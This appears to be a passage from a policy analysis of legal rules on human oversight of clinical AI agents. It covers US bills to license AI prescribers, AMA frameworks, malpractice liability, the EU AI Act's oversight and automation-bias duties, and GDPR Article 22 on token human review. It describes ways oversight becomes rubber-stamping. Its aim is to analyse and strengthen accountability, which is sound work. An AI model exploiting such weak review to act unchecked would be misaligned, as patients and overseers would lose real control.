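A treatment plan can therefore be at level A2, but a therapeutic conversation can't be at A3 even under supervision. In Boston, a physician watched each of AMIE's conversations live and could stop it, but that would not be enough if the conversation were therapy. This restriction makes sense because a harmful reply reaches the client before anyone can withdraw it. However, Illinois also rules out a chatbot that might help someone who can't get an appointment, and the Act doesn't require anyone to measure which effect is larger.

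The Act's definition of client consent excludes accepting general terms of use, as well as hovering over or closing a box on a screen. The Act has no comparable definition of the therapist's review. A therapist who clicked "approve" on a treatment plan without reading it would arguably break the law, but the record would look the same as if she had read it.

### Bills to let AI prescribe

Other legislators want to give software itself the authority to prescribe. H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system count under federal law as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it. The bill would therefore require evidence about the product, whereas Utah's pilot relies mainly on how often the software agrees with reviewing doctors.

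Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025. A 2026 resolution before the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' organisation, still describes it only as introduced. The bill looks very unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and it will lapse then if it has not passed.

Idaho's House Bill 945 and Iowa's HSB 766 would license AI providers that diagnose or prescribe without human supervision, and would require audits. PYMNTS reported in mid-2026 that lawmakers in both states had "advanced" the bills. Neither appears to have become law. Both legislatures normally finish in spring, so PYMNTS, reporting some weeks later, would probably have mentioned it if either bill had passed. HSB also stands for a House "study bill", which an Iowa House committee has yet to send on under a regular number. Bills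 that failed in 2026 would have to start again in 2027.

The idea could easily outlast these bills. According to the same AMA resolution, Cicero, a policy organisation in Texas, has written model legislation for autonomous AI providers, which legislators elsewhere can copy.

Licensing an AI system would change who answers for a bad decision more than it would change the software. A medical board can suspend a doctor, question her and make her retrain, and she has a career to lose. A board could also suspend a licensed AI system, but that would affect every patient who uses it at once. Audits suit software better, because an auditor can give a program thousands of test cases with planted errors, more than any doctor would agree to work through.

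### The AMA's position

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI systems as physicians, answering "Not AI" in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* The AMA announced that its delegates adopted policies in June 2026 stating that AI should be an assistive tool, should not make decisions autonomously, and should have physician oversight whenever it is used in patient care.

The governance framework that the AMA released in October seems to give agents slightly more room to act. Its main principle, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, is that agents that perform clinical functions must be supported by evidence and must keep performing well. Four questions guide the AMA's approach, covering which tasks an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions.

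Asking which tasks an agent may do, and in which situations, is more useful than asking whether a product is safe in general, and it matches Liu and Liu's approach of assigning a level to each action. The AMA's demand for continued performance also matters, because an update can change an agent after its trial. But the AMA can't enforce its demands. It also represents the physicians whose approval the software would replace, which is a reason to examine its arguments closely, though not to dismiss them.

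On 29 October the AMA released a second framework on how to divide responsibility for AI's decisions, actions and failures among the parties involved (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA presented it as a call for clear accountability.

### When the doctor signs a wrong draft

In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor and that this caused the injury. Once a doctor signs a drafted order, she is responsible for it, and the fact that software wrote it is a weak defence. The Federation of State Medical Boards similarly advised in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

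The outcome still depends on the error. If the agent drafts the woman's renewal at double the dose recorded in last month's note and the doctor signs it, she has a good claim, because a careful doctor would have checked the draft against the note. If the dose is right but she has been taking ibuprofen that nobody recorded, her claim is weaker. The doctor may have met the standard of care if careful doctors don't normally phone patients before a routine renewal. She could try to sue the vendor, but it would argue that its software worked correctly with the record it had and that a doctor made the final decision.

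The threat of a lawsuit gives doctors only a weak incentive to read any single draft carefully, because most missed errors cause no injury and most injuries never lead to a claim. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital care in New York in 1984, estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim.

Liability may encourage doctors to accept drafts. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked about 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors might, a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted the advice than if she had rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care gave her no similar protection. Participants read short written scenarios, whereas real trials have expert witnesses and lawyers on both sides. Still, a doctor who took the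 result seriously would need a strong reason to overrule a draft that looked like standard care.

The AMA has long wanted physicians' liability for using AI to stay limited and to follow existing malpractice law. For autonomous systems, it has argued since 2019 that developers should accept liability for misdiagnoses and system failures, and the company behind IDx-DR has said that it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses. This division is sensible where no doctor makes the decision, but it fits drafts less well, because the doctor carries most of the legal risk for errors that she has little chance of finding.

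A revised EU directive on product liability makes software companies easier to sue. Member states have to apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for a defect even without negligence. A doctor's signature doesn't remove that liability, although a court would still have to decide whether an agent that misses an unrecorded drug is defective.

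### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

European device law puts software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and an outside body has to assess it before sale. Unlike American law, it has no exemption for recommendations that a doctor can review. The rule would not cover an agent that only books appointments, but it would probably cover one that drafts prescriptions, whether or not a doctor signs them.

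The same assessment makes most medical AI "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 14 of the Act then requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name.

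It is unusual for a statute to name automation bias, as Article 14 does, and this goes further than the FDA's non-binding guidance. But the maker only has to support users' awareness of the bias. Planted errors misled the physicians in Qazi's trial despite their training on AI. A warning on the approval screen might satisfy much of this part of Article 14 without helping physicians catch more errors.

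Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A hospital that gave one doctor 140 renewals an hour would have trouble arguing that it had supported her properly, so Article 26 may be the better tool against rubber-stamping. However, the Act sets no minimum time per case, and no court has yet decided how much support is enough.

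Neither article requires a person to approve each action. Oversight can mean monitoring a system and being able to stop it, and an automated insulin pump could meet that requirement. European regulators already allow some autonomous medical software. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for a product that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal.

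The Act requires case-by-case verification in one area outside medicine. When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, two competent people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers evidently could have required a similar check for medical AI but chose not to. Such a requirement might not have achieved much, since nurses in Sydney rarely carried out the independent checks that their hospital required.

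None of these high-risk duties applies to medical software yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage of patients and the pricing of health insurance, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. Products already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly. A hospital could therefore be using an older drafting agent well after 2028 that has never been subject to Article 14.

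### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in Europe since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them similarly seriously. European data-protection authorities count decisions about access to health services as serious enough to qualify.

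An organization may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. An automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under the law, and both require suitable safeguards. A European version of Utah's final stage, in which software issues most renewals alone, would probably need the patient's explicit consent or a law written for the purpose.

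An organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, according to guidelines that the data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018. The person who signs must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. A doctor who signs fifty insurance denials in ten seconds would almost certainly fail this standard, and the law would treat the denials as fully automated.

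The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the protection in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms and called the details a trade secret. It also maintained that only the banks made decisions.

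The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court reasoned in part that if only the bank made a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from the agency, which did.

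The same reasoning could plausibly apply to medical software. Suppose a company sells hospitals a score that predicts which patients will benefit from rehabilitation, and doctors deny rehabilitation to nearly everyone with a low score. The company might then legally count as the decision-maker, even if doctors sign every refusal. The predicted length of stay in the nH Predict dispute would raise the same question in Europe. But the judgment was about contracts and a score that one company supplied to another, so it is uncertain whether it applies to a hospital that runs its own agent. The more direct argument in that case would be that the doctor's involvement is only token.

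It is also unclear how much a doctor must rely on a score to be relying on it "strongly". If doctors agree with a score 95% of the time, they may be following it, or they may be reaching the same answers independently because the score is good. A court could tell the difference only from cases in which the score conflicts with the other evidence, and the most informative would be those where the score was wrong.

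### Which tests a rubber stamp would pass

These rules set three different requirements: that the right person signs, that she is able to review the draft, and that she actually reviews it. What happens to a doctor who approves every draft unread depends on which of these requirements apply.

| Rule | Must a professional sign? | Must review be possible? | Must review be real? | Would a rubber stamp pass? |
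|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's exemption for decision support | No, but she must be the one who decides | Yes | No | Yes |
| Illinois therapy law, for treatment plans | Yes, she must approve | Not specified | Yes, but "review" has no definition | On paper |
| American malpractice law | No | No | Only as far as careful practice requires | Until it harms someone who sues |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | Yes | Partly, through duties on staffing and support | Probably |
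| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Yes, in effect | Yes | No, unless an exception applies |

Rules that require a signature, such as the American rule for controlled drugs, are the easiest to enforce but give regulators the least information, because a doctor who signs without reviewing anything still complies.

The FDA's exemption and most of Article 14 test a product's design. This is useful because a regulator can inspect the screen before the product reaches any patient, and a doctor can review only the evidence the product makes available. But these design tests don't measure whether she opens that evidence, so a vendor could pass the FDA's fourth test with an excellent explanation behind a link that nobody clicks.

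Article 22 is the strictest of these rules about the reviewer's conduct, which makes it the hardest to enforce. An investigator would have to reconstruct what the doctor looked at, how long she had, and whether she ever changed an outcome. Logs of opened documents would help. A few reversals wouldn't prove that she reviewed cases properly, because a doctor might correct obvious mistakes in names and dates but never question the treatment. The workload limit in Utah's draft bill would be easier to check, because an investigator could count cases. Some American insurance laws also require a clinician to consider the individual patient, but only before a denial.

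Article 22 also protects patients less often than its wording suggests. A patient who explicitly consents can receive a fully automated decision and then ask for a person to intervene. That may be good enough when treatment is refused, but a patient given the wrong prescription would first have to suspect an error.

A doctor whose review meets this standard may still miss an error. Some physicians in Biro's simulation edited a faulty draft but left the planted error in. They had full authority to change the draft and used it, so their review would probably raise no problem under Article 22.
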